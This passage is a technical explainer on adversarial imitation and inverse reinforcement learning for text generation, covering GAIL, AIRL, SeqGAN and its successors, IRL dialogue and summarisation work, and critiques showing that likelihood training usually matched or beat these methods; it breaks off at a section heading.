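# Why adversarial inverse reinforcement learning never became standard practice for language models

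## What is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and how does it apply to text?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is a machine-learning method for imitating behaviour. It uses demonstrations, which are recorded examples of somebody doing a task well, to train two neural networks against each other. One network, the policy, produces behaviour, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish that behaviour from the demonstrations. The discriminator's score serves as a reward that the policy learns to increase. When the method works, it produces a policy that behaves like the demonstrator and a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, that accounts for what the demonstrator did.

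Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) named the method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on simulated robots. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, also learn mostly by imitation, and their demonstrations are texts that people wrote. The method and similar ones therefore seemed well suited to language models, and researchers have tried versions of them on text since 2016, but none became standard practice.

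### Text as a series of decisions

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, and describes a task in terms of states, actions, transitions between states, and rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) applies these terms to text. The state is all the text so far, called the prefix. The action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the prefix. If the prefix is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is". *SeqGAN*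 (2016), an early adversarial method for text, uses the same description. Transitions are harder to predict in robotics, because how far a motor command moves a leg depends on friction, load and the ground, and usually nobody has the exact equations.

Below, s is the prefix, a is the next token, s' is the prefix with a appended, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy assigns to a after s.

Text lacks a built-in reward like the win or loss at the end of a chess game. Even with a reward, trial and error would have too many sentences to search. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) puts a typical vocabulary at 10,000 words or more and a sentence at 10 to 30 words. That gives roughly 10⁴⁰ to 10¹²⁰ possible sentences, so a policy that starts at random will practically never find a good one.

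### Likelihood training and exposure bias

The usual way round the missing reward is to copy. Likelihood training goes through real text and adjusts the model to raise the probability it gives to each token that the writer actually used. The quantity it lowers is

loss = − Σ log π(next token | prefix), summed over every position in the text.

A position adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave the writer's token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Developers use this loss in pretraining, on enormous collections of text, and again in supervised fine-tuning, on a smaller set of good answers. Roboticists call the same idea behavioural cloning, where a network learns to predict the expert's action from the situation. Sun and van der Schaar class both stages of language-model training as behavioural cloning.

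During cloning, the model learns to continue only prefixes that a person wrote, a setup usually called teacher forcing (*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). In use, the model continues its own prefixes. Ranzato and colleagues call this mismatch exposure bias. One odd word produces a prefix unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction less reliable, and the errors accumulate.

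Sun and van der Schaar repeat two results from earlier work on robotics. If a policy errs at a rate ε in situations the expert would have reached, the bound on its expected mistakes over T steps grows as T²ε. If the policy has instead learned the right action in the situations it reaches by itself, the bound grows only as Tε. For a text of 100 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 10 mistakes and Tε is 0.1. These are worst-case figures, so the actual number of mistakes may be lower. The smaller bound also assumes that an expert corrects the learner in whatever situations it reaches, and nobody can supply that for text on a large scale.

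A simpler fix mixes the model's own words into the prefix while keeping the original text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues show how this goes wrong. Suppose the reference sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The target for the next position is still "walk", so training pushes the model towards writing "walk" again. They instead had the model write whole sentences and trained it by reinforcement learning, with word overlap between output and reference as the reward. This does expose the model to its own prefixes, but overlap with one reference is a crude measure of good writing, so a natural next step is to learn the reward from examples too.

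### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the usual problem backwards: given the behaviour, find a reward that would explain it. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which later supplied the reward for most chatbots, works from people's comparisons of outputs instead.)

The problem as stated has too many answers. A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it "explains" any demonstration at all. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to narrow the field that most later work adopted. They treat the demonstrator as somebody who usually, though not always, does the better thing, with probabilities that rise exponentially with reward. For text this reads

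p(text) = exp(R(text)) / Z,

where R is the total reward of the text and Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible text, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A text whose reward is higher by one unit is about 2.7 times as likely. Mediocre texts stay possible, so an imperfect demonstrator no longer contradicts the theory. The formula is this simple only when transitions are deterministic, which for text they are. With uncertain physics it needs extra factors for the dynamics.

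Fitting R means raising the probability of the demonstrations, which raises the reward on the demonstrated texts and lowers it on texts that p itself would produce. Without the lowering, the reward could simply rise everywhere. But lowering it requires samples from p, and Z is a sum over those 10⁴⁰ or more sentences. Early applications computed Z exactly, which is practical only when the possible situations and actions are few and the transitions are known. Guided cost learning instead trains a second network to generate samples close to p and estimates Z from those. It alternates between improving the reward and improving the sampler, so the two networks have opposing goals, although nobody planned it that way. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) takes this algorithm as its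 starting point.

### Generative adversarial networks and GAIL

The contest came from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, pitted a generator, which makes samples, against a discriminator, which outputs the probability D that a sample is real. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks act on one number,

V = (average of log D over real data) + (average of log(1 − D) over generated data),

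which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's updates push down.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D = p / (p + q), where p is the probability of a sample under the real data distribution and q is its probability under the generator. A sample that is equally likely under both gets 1/2. With this discriminator, lowering V is equivalent to reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ. V reaches its minimum when the generator matches the data distribution exactly and D is 1/2 everywhere.

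Goodfellow and colleagues already knew that training is harder in practice. Early on, the discriminator can reject the generator's poor samples so confidently that the generator gets almost no learning signal, so they changed the generator's objective. They also warned that a generator trained too long without updating the discriminator can lose its variety, which is now called mode collapse. Their convergence proof assumes that training adjusts the probabilities directly. Training a real network adjusts its parameters instead, so the proof no longer applies, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out.

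Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, brought the game to imitation. Their starting complaint was that IRL algorithms run a full round of reinforcement learning inside every update of the reward, and that many users want only the policy anyway. They proved that inferring a reward and then optimising it comes down to matching how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there. A discriminator can check that match directly. Their algorithm, GAIL, goes round this loop:

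1. Run the current policy and record its state–action pairs. With text, that means having the model write.
2. Update the discriminator to separate these pairs from the demonstrated ones.
3. Turn the discriminator's output on the policy's pairs into a reward, and take a small reinforcement-learning step to increase it.

From here on, D is the probability that a sample came from the demonstrations. Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that it came from the policy, so they train the policy to reduce log D. In our notation, their rule becomes a reward of −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Some later papers instead use a reward of log D, which is never positive. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compared several reward rules on small video games and found that those with mostly negative rewards did badly, probably because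 the agent does best by ending the game early. A language model can end its text at any moment, so it could have the same problem.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60 percent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching arm. Although GAIL generally needed few demonstrations, it needed about as many trial runs as the expert policy had needed to learn from the true reward.

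GAIL does not produce a reusable reward. Once the policy matches the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input, so its score carries no information about the expert's goal.

### From GAIL to AIRL

Finn and colleagues found the repair in a small change to the discriminator. An ordinary one has to learn the whole ratio p / (p + q) from scratch. Some policies, however, can compute the probability of their own output, and language models are among them. In that case q is available already and only p needs learning. They wrote p in the maximum-entropy form, exp(R)/Z, and put it into the formula:

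D = (exp(R)/Z) / (exp(R)/Z + q).

The discriminator now contains an explicit reward. This version of the adversarial game is provably the same algorithm as guided cost learning, which a different research community had developed. The discriminator's optimal value of Z is the sampling estimate of the sum over all texts, and its update to R equals the IRL update. The generator is trained to collect reward while keeping its output varied, as IRL requires.

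That result was pure theory. Fu and colleagues implemented it and found that it hardly worked, because a discriminator that judges whole trajectories overfits and gives the policy a poor signal. Only on the easiest of four benchmark tasks did it learn anything useful. Their method, AIRL, judges one step at a time:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

Here f is learned, and the other term is the policy's own probability, π(a|s). The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). The second term rewards variety, since it is close to zero for a token the policy picks nearly every time and large for one it rarely picks.

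At the ideal end point D is again 1/2, but now that implies exp(f) = π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's own probability for that token. This is enough for imitation. As a description of what the demonstrator wants it is poor, because it amounts to "do here what the demonstrator did here" and may lead nowhere useful once circumstances change. AIRL therefore splits f in two:

f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

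The term g is the reward for being in a state, and it is kept after training. The term h tracks how promising a state is and is discarded, while the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for a little less. f has this form because of an older theorem that adding γh(s') − h(s) to any reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. When γ is 1, the h terms cancel when summed over a text, leaving only the value at the end minus the value at the start. Watching the demonstrator therefore can't distinguish two rewards that differ only in this way. If f had no separate h, the learned reward would absorb the difference. Fu and colleagues prove that with h included, and under certain conditions on the environment, g equals the true reward up to a constant.

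AIRL's training loop differs from GAIL's only in the reward formula. The two performed about equally in plain imitation with 50 demonstrations per task. On a simulated four-legged "ant", GAIL scored 1,359 and AIRL 1,239, compared with 1,538 for the expert. On a running "half-cheetah", GAIL scored 1,643 and AIRL 1,840.

AIRL's advantage was clearest when the agent's body changed. Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank two of the ant's legs, then trained a new policy on the reward that AIRL had learned from the original ant. The altered ant learned to turn to face its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130. The GAIL policy, transferred without retraining, scored −59 and did not move forward. A policy with access to the true reward scored 316, so the AIRL policy still fell well short. The portable, state-only reward also lowered AIRL's performance on the ordinary half-cheetah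 task, where it scored just 892.

### A worked example with two continuations

Suppose the prefix "The color of the sky is" has only two possible continuations. The demonstrator writes "blue" with probability 0.7 and "grey" with probability 0.3. The policy still assigns equal probability to both.

| | "blue" | "grey" |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Policy's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
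| Best discriminator output, D | 0.583 | 0.375 |
| Reward, log D/(1 − D) | 0.336 | −0.511 |

The discriminator's outputs, 0.7/1.2 and 0.3/0.8, come from the formula p / (p + q). The reward is then log(p/q), which is positive where the policy writes something too rarely and negative where it writes it too often. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) uses this relation to compare the whole family of methods.

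The policy's average reward is 0.5 × 0.336 + 0.5 × (−0.511), or −0.087. That number is minus the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, one of two standard measures of how far the policy is from the demonstrator:

reverse KL = Σ π log(π/p), an average over what the policy writes;

forward KL = Σ p log(p/π), an average over what the demonstrator writes.

Raising the average reward therefore lowers the reverse KL, as long as the discriminator is kept up to date. When the policy gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, it matches the demonstrator, so D is 1/2 and the reward is zero for both words.

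The discriminator needs to be updated as the policy changes. Suppose it stays frozen while the policy is trained to maximize the reward in the table. The best response is to write "blue" every time, which raises the average reward to 0.336. But the reverse KL also rises, from 0.087 to 0.357, so the policy has become a worse imitation even though its score improved. Retraining the discriminator on the new output changes the reward for "blue" to −0.357, and the policy shifts back away from it. AIRL's form helps here if f is already accurate. In that case, f holds log 0.7 and log 0.3, which depend only on the demonstrator, so filling in the policy's new probability corrects the reward immediately. Finn and colleagues hoped that this independence would make training steadier.

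### Forward and reverse KL

In the example, the forward KL is 0.082, close to the reverse KL. The two can differ much more when rare events are involved. Suppose the demonstrator produces a nonsense word once in a million times, while the policy produces it once in a hundred and still splits the rest 70 to 30, as the demonstrator does. The forward KL is then 0.010 and the reverse KL is 0.082, about eight times as much. At that error rate per token, about 63 percent of 100-token texts will contain at least one nonsense word. The forward KL is larger when the policy omits something the demonstrator does. A policy that only writes "blue" has a reverse KL of 0.357 and an infinite forward KL, because it gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does 30 percent of the time.

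Likelihood training minimises the forward KL, which pushes a model to cover everything in the data, even if it also gives some probability to things that nobody would write. Minimising the reverse KL keeps the model close to what the demonstrator does, but can reduce variety. Researchers call these tendencies mode-covering and mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution, such as one of several good ways to do a task. If half the drivers in the data pass a tree on the left and half on the right, a model that averages the two will hit the tree. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, report that both cloning and GAIL often blend such alternatives, and argue for using reverse KL to prevent this. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also chooses reverse KL, on the grounds that forward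 KL can produce dangerous behaviour.

Finn and colleagues made a similar argument for text, where the aim is to avoid "nonsensical sentences". Their argument applies only when the model is too small to represent the data properly. A model large enough to represent both "blue" and "grey" can do so without putting probability between them.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether the direction of the KL explains why adversarial imitation works on simulated robots. Cloning minimises forward KL on the expert's actions, in situations that the expert reached. AIRL minimises reverse KL, and GAIL the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on situations and actions together. AIRL therefore differs from cloning both in the direction of the KL and in matching situations. To separate the two, the researchers built FAIRL, which minimises forward KL but still matches situations. With four demonstrations on the half-cheetah,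 cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924, and results on three other simulated bodies were similar. The gain came mainly from training the policy on situations that it reaches by itself, and exposure bias is the result of lacking that training. Whether mode-seeking also helps remained open, since a test would need experts who do the same task in several different ways, as people do when they write text.

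### Why text looked like a good target

Much of what makes these methods awkward on robots is absent from text. GAIL's main drawback was the amount of practice it needed in the environment, but a language model's environment is just a program that appends a token. AIRL needs the policy's exact probability for each action, which a language model already computes. Demonstrations are plentiful, and a good reward for prose is very hard to write down. Most importantly, a policy that learns from a discriminator trains on its own prefixes, which directly addresses exposure bias. Finn and colleagues ended their paper by hoping that combining adversarial training with generators of known probability would bring "wider applicability to discrete problems such as language".

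Eight years later, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the same premises: most language-model training is imitation, likelihood training dominates because it is simple and scales well, and IRL can make better use of the sequential structure of text.

The robot results themselves gave reason to doubt that the advantage over cloning would carry over to text. The large wins came with only a handful of demonstrations, four in the half-cheetah comparison. Ho and Ermon had criticized cloning because it tends to succeed only when data are abundant, but language models are trained on abundant text.

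## What was tried on text before large pretrained models?

In adversarial training for images, the generator outputs pixel values, and the discriminator's gradient shows how to change each value slightly to make the picture look more real. Text generators choose from a fixed set of words, so their output can't be adjusted slightly in this way. Some researchers replaced words with continuous approximations, but most turned to reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the finished output.

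Between 2016 and 2019, researchers published a series of methods, many of them meant to fix a fault in an earlier one. The generators were mostly small recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and carry a summary of it forward. They usually produced single sentences or short extracts of 10 to 40 words.

### SeqGAN

*SeqGAN* has a discriminator that judges whole sentences. The generator learns by policy gradient. It writes a sentence and then moves its parameters in the direction

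Σ Q · ∇ log π(token | prefix), summed over the tokens it wrote.

Here ∇ log π is the direction that raises the token's log-probability fastest, and Q estimates the token's value. Likelihood training takes the same kind of step, except that a person wrote the tokens and Q is always 1.

Q is hard to find because D applies only to finished sentences. If every token received the score of the whole sentence, one bad word at the end would count against all the good words before it. SeqGAN gives each token its own credit by sampling. After each token, the generator finishes the sentence several times, the discriminator scores the finished versions, and the average is the token's Q. If three completions of "The color of the sky is blue" score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, then the Q for "blue" is 0.4. Generating these completions takes a lot of compute.

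The generator first learns from real text by maximum likelihood. The discriminator then learns to recognise the generator's output, and after that training alternates between the two.

SeqGAN's main test used artificial data. It took a recurrent network with random parameters, called the oracle, as the true source of the language and sampled 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens from it for training. Other models' output was then scored by its average negative log-probability under the oracle, so lower is better. Random tokens scored 10.310, likelihood training 9.038 and SeqGAN 8.736. A generator trained with word overlap with the training data as its reward, instead of a discriminator's output, scored 8.946, so the learned reward did better than the fixed one.

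This grade is an average over what the model writes, so it does not penalise the model for what it leaves out. A generator that produced only the oracle's most probable sequence would do very well. The grade is the reverse KL without the part that rewards variety, which leaves only the penalty on unlikely output. Later critics objected that a likelihood-trained model can also give up variety for a better grade by sampling at a lower temperature, which makes probable words still more probable.

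In a test on real text, SeqGAN was trained on 16,394 Chinese quatrains. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged whether a human or a machine had written each of 60 poems, 20 from SeqGAN, 20 from likelihood training and 20 written by people. They judged SeqGAN's poems to be human 54 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for likelihood training and 60 percent for the real poems. The gain was smaller on Barack Obama's speeches, where SeqGAN had a BLEU score of 0.427 and likelihood training 0.416. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in the output, here up to four words long, also occur in reference texts.

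The results depended on the training schedule. When the generator took many steps for each discriminator update, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Training was stable when the generator took only one step between longer rounds of discriminator training.

### Repairs to the reward

Early rewards carry almost no information because nearly everything the generator writes is bad. To address this, Che, Li and colleagues (2017) proposed MaliGAN in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*. MaliGAN weights each sample by D/(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the sample is real, and then rescales the weights within the batch. If two samples get D values of 0.01 and 0.03, both raw rewards are close to zero, but the rescaled weights are about 0.25 and 0.75, so the generator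 still learns which sample was better. When D is accurate, the weighted update approximates likelihood training on real data. The full method also starts each sample from a real prefix and gradually shortens that prefix. On the Penn Treebank, about a million words of news text, they reported a test perplexity of 123.8, against 138.2 for likelihood training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Their best generator had 200 hidden units, and they left larger datasets to future work.

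Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, thought that classifying text only as real or fake was too crude for something as varied as language. Their RankGAN replaces the discriminator with a ranker, which ranks a generated sentence among human-written ones by how closely each resembles a set of human reference sentences. The generator's reward increases as its sentence ranks higher. RankGAN scored 8.247 on the oracle test, and human judges gave its Chinese poems 4.52, compared with 3.58 for SeqGAN's and 6.69 for real ones.

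A single score for a whole sentence also becomes less helpful as sentences get longer. In *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017) introduced LeakGAN, which gave the generator the features that the discriminator computes internally. At each word, a "manager" module uses these features to set a direction to move in, and a "worker" module picks the word and is rewarded for moving that way. To limit mode collapse, they added a round of likelihood training after every 15 adversarial rounds. LeakGAN scored 7.038 on the oracle test. In a separate test, 62 people judged its news sentences to be real 55 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for SeqGAN's sentences and 65 percent for real ones. LeakGAN's sentences still had errors in meaning, such as one in which militants are arrested over "the murder of the same incident".

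It is hard to credit adversarial training with all of LeakGAN's gain. Guo and colleagues observed that their generator already outperformed the others after pretraining, so part of the improvement came from its architecture. They also lowered the temperature when sampling, which tends to make output safer and less varied.

*MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) changed the generator's task to filling in blanks in a real text. The discriminator, which knows the surrounding real words, scores each filled-in token separately. A third network, the critic, predicts the reward to come, and the generator learns from the difference between the actual and predicted reward, which is much less noisy than the reward alone. Raters comparing 40-word film reviews preferred MaskGAN's in 44.3 percent of comparisons and those from the same network trained by likelihood in 18.3 percent. On news extracts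 the margin was narrower, 35.0 to 26.3 percent. Fedus and colleagues acknowledged some mode collapse: 88.2 percent of the four-word sequences in MaskGAN's samples were unique, against 92.6 percent for likelihood training. The model's perplexity on real text rose steadily during adversarial training and reached 400 in the version that produced the final samples, but they argued that perplexity is a poor guide to sample quality.

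### The dialogue model of 2017

Dialogue looked like a promising application because likelihood-trained chatbots answered too many questions with "I don't know", a plausible reply to almost anything. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, trained a discriminator on pairs of context and reply, so that a dull reply would lose reward if it made the exchange look machine-made. They gave each word its own reward, either by sampling five completions, as in SeqGAN, or by training the discriminator on unfinished replies, which was faster but less accurate.

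Adversarial training on its own broke down after a few hours, even though the generator had started from a likelihood-trained model. Li, Monroe and colleagues attribute this to the reward. If the generator gets slightly worse by accident and the discriminator learns to recognise all of the generator's replies, every reply gets a low reward. The generator then has no information about what a good reply looks like, and it is very unlikely to produce one at random. To address this, they followed each adversarial update with an ordinary likelihood update on the human reply.

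Judges compared 200 of the resulting replies with those of a likelihood-trained system that re-ranked its candidate replies to favour specific ones. They preferred the adversarial replies 62 percent of the time and the others 18 percent. For simulated conversations of three turns, the figures were 72 and 10 percent. The adversarial replies fooled a separately trained classifier only 9.8 percent of the time, which was about twice the rate for plain likelihood training but far below the 50 percent that perfect imitation would score. The same method brought no clear gain in machine translation. Li, Monroe and colleagues suspected that it helps most where many different outputs are acceptable, as in conversation.

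Likelihood training was therefore part of these methods as well as a baseline for them. SeqGAN and MaskGAN started from it, and LeakGAN and the dialogue model repeated it during training to stop the generator from drifting.

### Inverse reinforcement learning with a reward for every word

These systems used the discriminator's score as a training signal, useful only against the current generator, and none of them tried to recover a reward in the sense of IRL. *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied the maximum-entropy model of the demonstrator, p(text) = exp(R(text))/Z, to sentences. It aimed to fix both sparse rewards and mode collapse.

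Their reward for a text is a sum over its words,

R(text) = Σ r(s, a),

where a small network computes r from the prefix s and the next word a. Each word has its own reward from the start, so nobody has to divide up a verdict on the whole sentence. Training alternates between two steps.

1. The reward step fits R to the real texts. As in guided cost learning, the generator's samples stand in for samples from p, and Shi and colleagues correct for the difference. Each sample gets a weight proportional to exp(R)/q, where q is the probability the generator gave it. A sample counts for more if the reward makes it common under p but the generator seldom writes it.
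2. The generator step is a policy gradient on the average reward plus an entropy bonus, which is larger when the generator spreads its probability over more texts.

Without the bonus, the generator would do best by repeating the highest-scoring text, like the policy that always wrote "blue". The bonus makes the generator's objective equal to log Z minus the reverse KL from the generator to p. Since Z doesn't depend on the generator, the generator does best by matching p exactly, including p's less likely texts.

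Shi and colleagues also argue more generally that IRL should resist mode collapse. They say GANs collapse partly because the Jensen–Shannon divergence contains a reverse KL term, which discourages the generator from writing anything absent from the training data, whereas the target in IRL, exp(R)/Z, is never zero. This argument is weaker than it looks, because their generator also minimises a reverse KL, and a probability can be above zero but too small to have any effect. The entropy bonus is a better explanation, which they also mention when discussing their results.

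Shi and colleagues still needed sampled completions, even with a reward for each word. A word's value includes the rewards of the words that follow it, and they estimated those by having the generator finish the sentence.

The networks were tiny, with 32 units in the generator's hidden layer for oracle sequences of 20 tokens, 64 for sequences of 40, and 128 for real text. One real dataset had 80,000 image captions from COCO, averaging 12.8 words, with a vocabulary of 4,939. The other had 80,000 sentences from film reviews, averaging 19.6 words.

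Training also needed careful tuning. The generator needed likelihood pretraining, and the best amount varied by task. It was 50 passes over the data for sequences of 20 tokens, but only 10 for sequences of 40. Shi and colleagues found that the reward had to be well trained before each generator update, and settled on ten reward updates per generator update.

Their oracle scores were the best reported up to then. They took the scores of the competing methods from the earlier papers.

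| Oracle score (lower is better) | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 9.038 | 10.411 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 | 10.310 |
| RankGAN | 8.247 | 9.958 |
| LeakGAN | 7.038 | 7.191 |
| IRL (Shi and colleagues) | 6.913 | 7.083 |
| The oracle's own sequences | 5.750 | 4.071 |

On 20-token sequences, SeqGAN closes about 9 percent of the gap between likelihood training and the oracle's own sequences, LeakGAN 61 percent, and IRL 65 percent.

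The stronger evidence for IRL is the variety of the text it generated. Shi and colleagues computed BLEU in both directions. Forward BLEU measures how closely generated sentences match real ones. Backward BLEU measures how closely real sentences match generated ones, so a high score requires the generator to cover the range of the data. On the captions, with sequences of up to four words, LeakGAN scored 0.699 forward. Real captions scored only 0.598, which suggests that LeakGAN was repeating safe patterns. Its backward score was 0.549, about the same as likelihood training (0.551) and higher than SeqGAN (0.513). IRL scored 0.586 forward and 0.660 backward, both close to the scores for real captions.

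Shi and colleagues also showed 20 sentences from each method to 20 people, who marked each sentence as real or not.

| Share of votes for "real" | Captions |
|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.205 |
| SeqGAN | 0.450 |
| LeakGAN | 0.543 |
| IRL | 0.550 |
| Real captions | 0.725 |

With 400 votes per method, the difference between IRL and LeakGAN on captions was about three votes. The difference was larger on film reviews, 0.463 to 0.385, but again with only 20 sentences from each method. All of these tests measure the generated text. Shi and colleagues did not test the learned reward by itself, for example by training a new generator on it.

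### AIRL for film dialogue

Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke made the most direct early attempt to bring AIRL to language in *Dialogue Generation* (2018). They started from the 2017 dialogue model, whose reward was unstable and whose generator could settle on one reply for every context, sometimes an ungrammatical one.

They built two systems. The first, DG-AIL, follows GAIL. It keeps the generator and discriminator of the 2017 model and adds an entropy bonus to the generator's objective. The second, DG-AIRL, replaces the discriminator with a network that computes a reward for each word of a reply:

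1. A recurrent encoder with two layers of 1,024 units compresses the last two turns of the conversation into a summary.
2. A second recurrent encoder, with one layer of 1,024 units, starts from that summary and reads the reply so far. Its output represents the current state.
3. The state and the next word each pass through a small feed-forward network.
4. A third feed-forward network combines the two results into one number, the reward for that word in that state.

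DG-AIRL trains its reward with the importance-sampled objective of guided cost learning, much as Shi and colleagues did. Despite its name, it lacks AIRL's special discriminator and the split of f into a reward g and a shaping term h. That split was the part of AIRL meant to make a learned reward portable.

The data came from the scripts of more than 600 films, cut into three-turn dialogues, with about 157,000 for training and 19,000 each for validation and testing. Training again included likelihood updates on the human replies.

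Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke automatically scored how close the words of a generated reply were in meaning to those of the real one. On the measure that compares averages over all the words, DG-AIRL scored 0.589, likelihood training 0.563 and DG-AIL 0.553. On a measure that matches words one by one, DG-AIL scored highest at 0.171, but all three were within 0.004 of each other. The researchers doubted that such measures capture the quality of a reply, and relied on human judges instead.

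In direct comparisons, judges preferred DG-AIRL to likelihood training 44 percent of the time and likelihood training 27 percent of the time, with the rest tied. They preferred DG-AIRL to the 2017 model by 47 percent to 28, and to DG-AIL by 36 percent to 27. Other judges rated replies one at a time, giving 0 for unusable, 1 for acceptable but generic, and 2 for good.

| | Average rating | Unusable | Good |
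|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dialogue model | 0.39 | 70% | 9% |
| Likelihood training | 0.40 | 69% | 9% |
| VHRED | 0.49 | 63% | 12% |
| DG-AIL | 0.53 | 59% | 12% |
| DG-AIRL | 0.54 | 59% | 13% |

The 2017 model and DG-AIL differ only in the entropy bonus, so the bonus accounts for the rise from 0.39 to 0.53. The learned reward that distinguishes DG-AIRL added another 0.01, although DG-AIRL did somewhat better in the direct comparisons. VHRED, a non-adversarial model that uses random variables to add variety, reached 0.49. The 2017 model did no better here than likelihood training, although it had won by a large margin in its own paper, which used different data and a different competing system.

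Even the best system gave an unusable reply more than half the time. The judges also often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke blamed this partly on the short contexts, since a line of film dialogue is hard to judge after only one or two others.

They suggested using the recovered reward to evaluate replies from other models but left this to future work. Such an evaluation would have tested what AIRL is supposed to add to imitation.

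### A late example in summarisation

By 2022, researchers could start from pretrained models, as TextGAIL, a GAIL-style method for text, had already done. Fu, Xiong and Dong (2022), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Text Summarization*, used BART, a pretrained model with about 140 million parameters in its smaller version. They asked much less of IRL. Instead of learning a reward from nothing, they chose four measures of a summary by hand and let IRL learn only the weights:

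- ROUGE, the word overlap with a human-written summary;
- novelty, the amount of phrasing that doesn't come from the article;
- coverage, the share of words that does;
- compression, the length relative to the article.

The weights follow the same rule as in Shi and colleagues' reward step, with human summaries as the demonstrations. The generator's loss still includes a small likelihood term because training on ROUGE alone can make a model repeat itself.

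On news articles, the smaller BART scored 39.04 on ROUGE after likelihood training, 41.89 after reinforcement learning with a fixed ROUGE reward, and 42.21 with IRL. The learned weights had a much larger effect on phrasing. Novelty scores were 14 after likelihood training, 26 with the fixed reward and 59 with IRL, compared with 78 for human summaries. With the larger BART on how-to articles, IRL raised the overlap in single words but lowered the overlap in word pairs from 19.02 to 17.52.

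The IRL news summaries scored 57 on an automatic check of factual consistency, well below the 83 for likelihood training. Fu, Xiong and Dong considered this a success because human summaries scored 41 and the model was meant to produce similar ones. They attributed the lower scores to more original phrasing, and found that IRL lost less consistency than the other methods for a given amount of novelty.

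This kind of reward is easy to inspect. During training, ROUGE and novelty kept positive weights, while coverage gradually lost importance. But the reward is limited to what the four measures can express. Three judges compared 100 pairs of news summaries and found the IRL version closer to the human summary than the fixed-reward version in 55.67 percent of cases. Any two judges agreed 57.33 percent of the time.

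## Did these methods beat ordinary likelihood training?

Most early papers reported that these methods beat likelihood training. Between 2018 and 2020, other researchers repeated the comparison with better measures and more tuning, and found that likelihood training did at least as well and usually better. Many of the reported gains had come with a loss of variety that the original measures couldn't detect.

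### Why one repeated sentence could win

*SeqGAN* introduced the two measures that most of its successors adopted. The oracle score stands in for a human judge who decides whether a person could have written each sample, but it does not penalize a model for what it leaves out. Lower scores are better. In the earlier example, where the demonstrator writes "blue" 70 percent of the time and "grey" 30 percent, the demonstrator's own output would score 0.611, while a model that always writes "blue" would score 0.357.

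Real text has no oracle, so SeqGAN used BLEU with the whole test set as the reference. In translation, BLEU compares an output with a few correct translations of the same sentence, but in SeqGAN's version a word sequence counts as correct if it occurs anywhere in the test set. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) point out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that a model that repeated one good sentence forever would get a perfect score.

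Human ratings have the same weakness. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, note that raters usually see one sentence at a time, so a model that repeats a few very good sentences will do well.

### Measures of variety

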